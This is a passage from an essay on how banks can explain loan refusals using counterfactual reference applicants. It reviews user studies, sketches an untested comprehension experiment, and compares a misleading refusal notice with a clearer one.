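Other studies mainly measure which explanations people like. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), about 200 people rated counterfactual explanations on qualities such as completeness, fairness and complexity. Feasibility and trust were the best predictors of overall satisfaction. Satisfaction is therefore a risky target for a bank, which could please applicants with a reference that seems within reach even if matching it would not get them the loan.

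To test whether people understand an explanation, researchers have to ask questions that have correct answers. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes an experiment that did this with 127 people, who received counterfactual or causal explanations of automated decisions. The experiment measured how accurately they understood the decisions separately from their satisfaction and their trust in the system. Again, the counterfactual explanations compared a case with a changed version of itself.

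There appears to be no published experiment that explains one refusal to applicants against several named references and then tests what they have understood. The loan model shows how to run one. Participants would read the declined applicant's file and one of four letters, which compares the applicant with A, with B, with both or with nobody. They would then answer three questions about changes to the file:

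1. Would the bank approve the loan if the applicant had missed no payments? (No.)
2. Would it approve the loan if the debt percentage fell to 30? (No.)
3. Would it approve the loan if the debt percentage fell to 15? (Yes.)

People who read the letter about A could well do worse on the second question than people who get no comparison, because A got the loan with a debt percentage of 30. The comparison would then mislead people about what to do, even though it is accurate.

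### Presenting the comparison

Until somebody runs that experiment, a bank must rely on indirect evidence. The best-supported rule is to name the reference and say why the bank chose it, because an attribution has no definite meaning without its reference and the legal experts asked for this kind of information unprompted. One sentence is enough, such as "We compared you with an applicant who has the same income as you."

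The letter should also show both values for every reason it gives, such as "Your debts are 40 percent of your income, compared with 30 percent" instead of "Your debts are too high", so that the applicant can notice a mistake. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) describes a workable format, a table that shows the original case beside the changed one, with the differences highlighted and a short description. All the participants saw that format, so the study doesn't show that it is better than plain sentences.

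The evidence for giving few reasons is weaker. Buçinca and colleagues' shorter explanations taught people more, but they also differed from the longer ones in other ways. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' audit, reviewers were less confident when the attributions were concentrated on a few features, but every screen showed four features, so the audit didn't test how many reasons to give. The practical argument for giving few reasons in a letter is that each extra one adds two values for the reader to compare. A bank can leave out a reason that accounts for little of the gap and wouldn't have affected the decision.

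Finally, the letter has to distinguish between how the applicant differs from the reference and what the applicant should change. It should cover these in separate paragraphs and state clearly if matching the reference on one feature would not be enough. This follows from the arithmetic of the loan model and doesn't depend on any experiment.

Applicants may also want a comparison that the bank didn't think of. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, had more than 60 people use explanations of a credit model and a heart disease model. Some got a fixed page with all the information, and others used interactive versions, one of which let them ask their own questions. Explanations that answered more of people's questions were significantly more effective. The study didn't test comparison with a reference, but it suggests inviting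 applicants to ask for another comparison.

### Two notices

Here is a poor notice to the declined applicant:

> We have declined your application. The reasons were your missed payments (64%), your debts (27%) and your income (9%). To improve your chances next time, please work on these points in the order shown.

The percentages are correct shares of the 110-point gap between the applicant and A, but the notice doesn't mention A, so the applicant will read them as shares of the reason for the refusal. Income is on the list only because A scored 10 points more than necessary. The advice is worse, because the applicant can't remove the missed payments, and removing them wouldn't be enough.

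A better notice could read:

> We have declined your application because it scored 500 points and we need at least 600. We compared you with an invented example applicant who has your income of 40,000, no missed payments, and as much debt as we would accept in that case. You have missed two payments, and you spend 40 percent of your income on debt, compared with the example applicant's 30 percent. The missed payments account for most of the difference between the two scores, and debt accounts for the rest. If the example applicant had also missed two payments, the whole difference would come from debt. These differences are not a list of things to change, because reducing your debt payments to 30 percent of your income would not be enough while the missed payments are on your record. If you reduce your debt payments from 16,000 to 6,000 a year, keep the same income and miss no more payments,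 we will approve a new application within the next twelve months. If any of your figures are wrong, you can send us the correct ones and we will recalculate your score. You can also ask us to compare you with a different example.

The example applicant is the counterfactual file used earlier as a reference, with shares of −70 for missed payments and −30 for debt. These two reasons therefore account for the whole shortfall, and the notice doesn't reveal A's finances.

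The bank can produce such an example for other applicants with missed payments by keeping their income, removing the missed payments and finding the highest debt percentage that it would approve. This fails for incomes below 10 thousand, because the bank would refuse those applicants even if they had no debt. However, the notice doesn't mention that a higher income would also help. An applicant who expects a pay rise would need a different example, which is one reason for the last sentence of the letter.

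Nobody has tested either notice. Before sending the second one, the bank could show it to a few dozen people and ask them whether cutting debt to 30 percent would secure the loan. If many of them say yes, the bank should rewrite the third paragraph.
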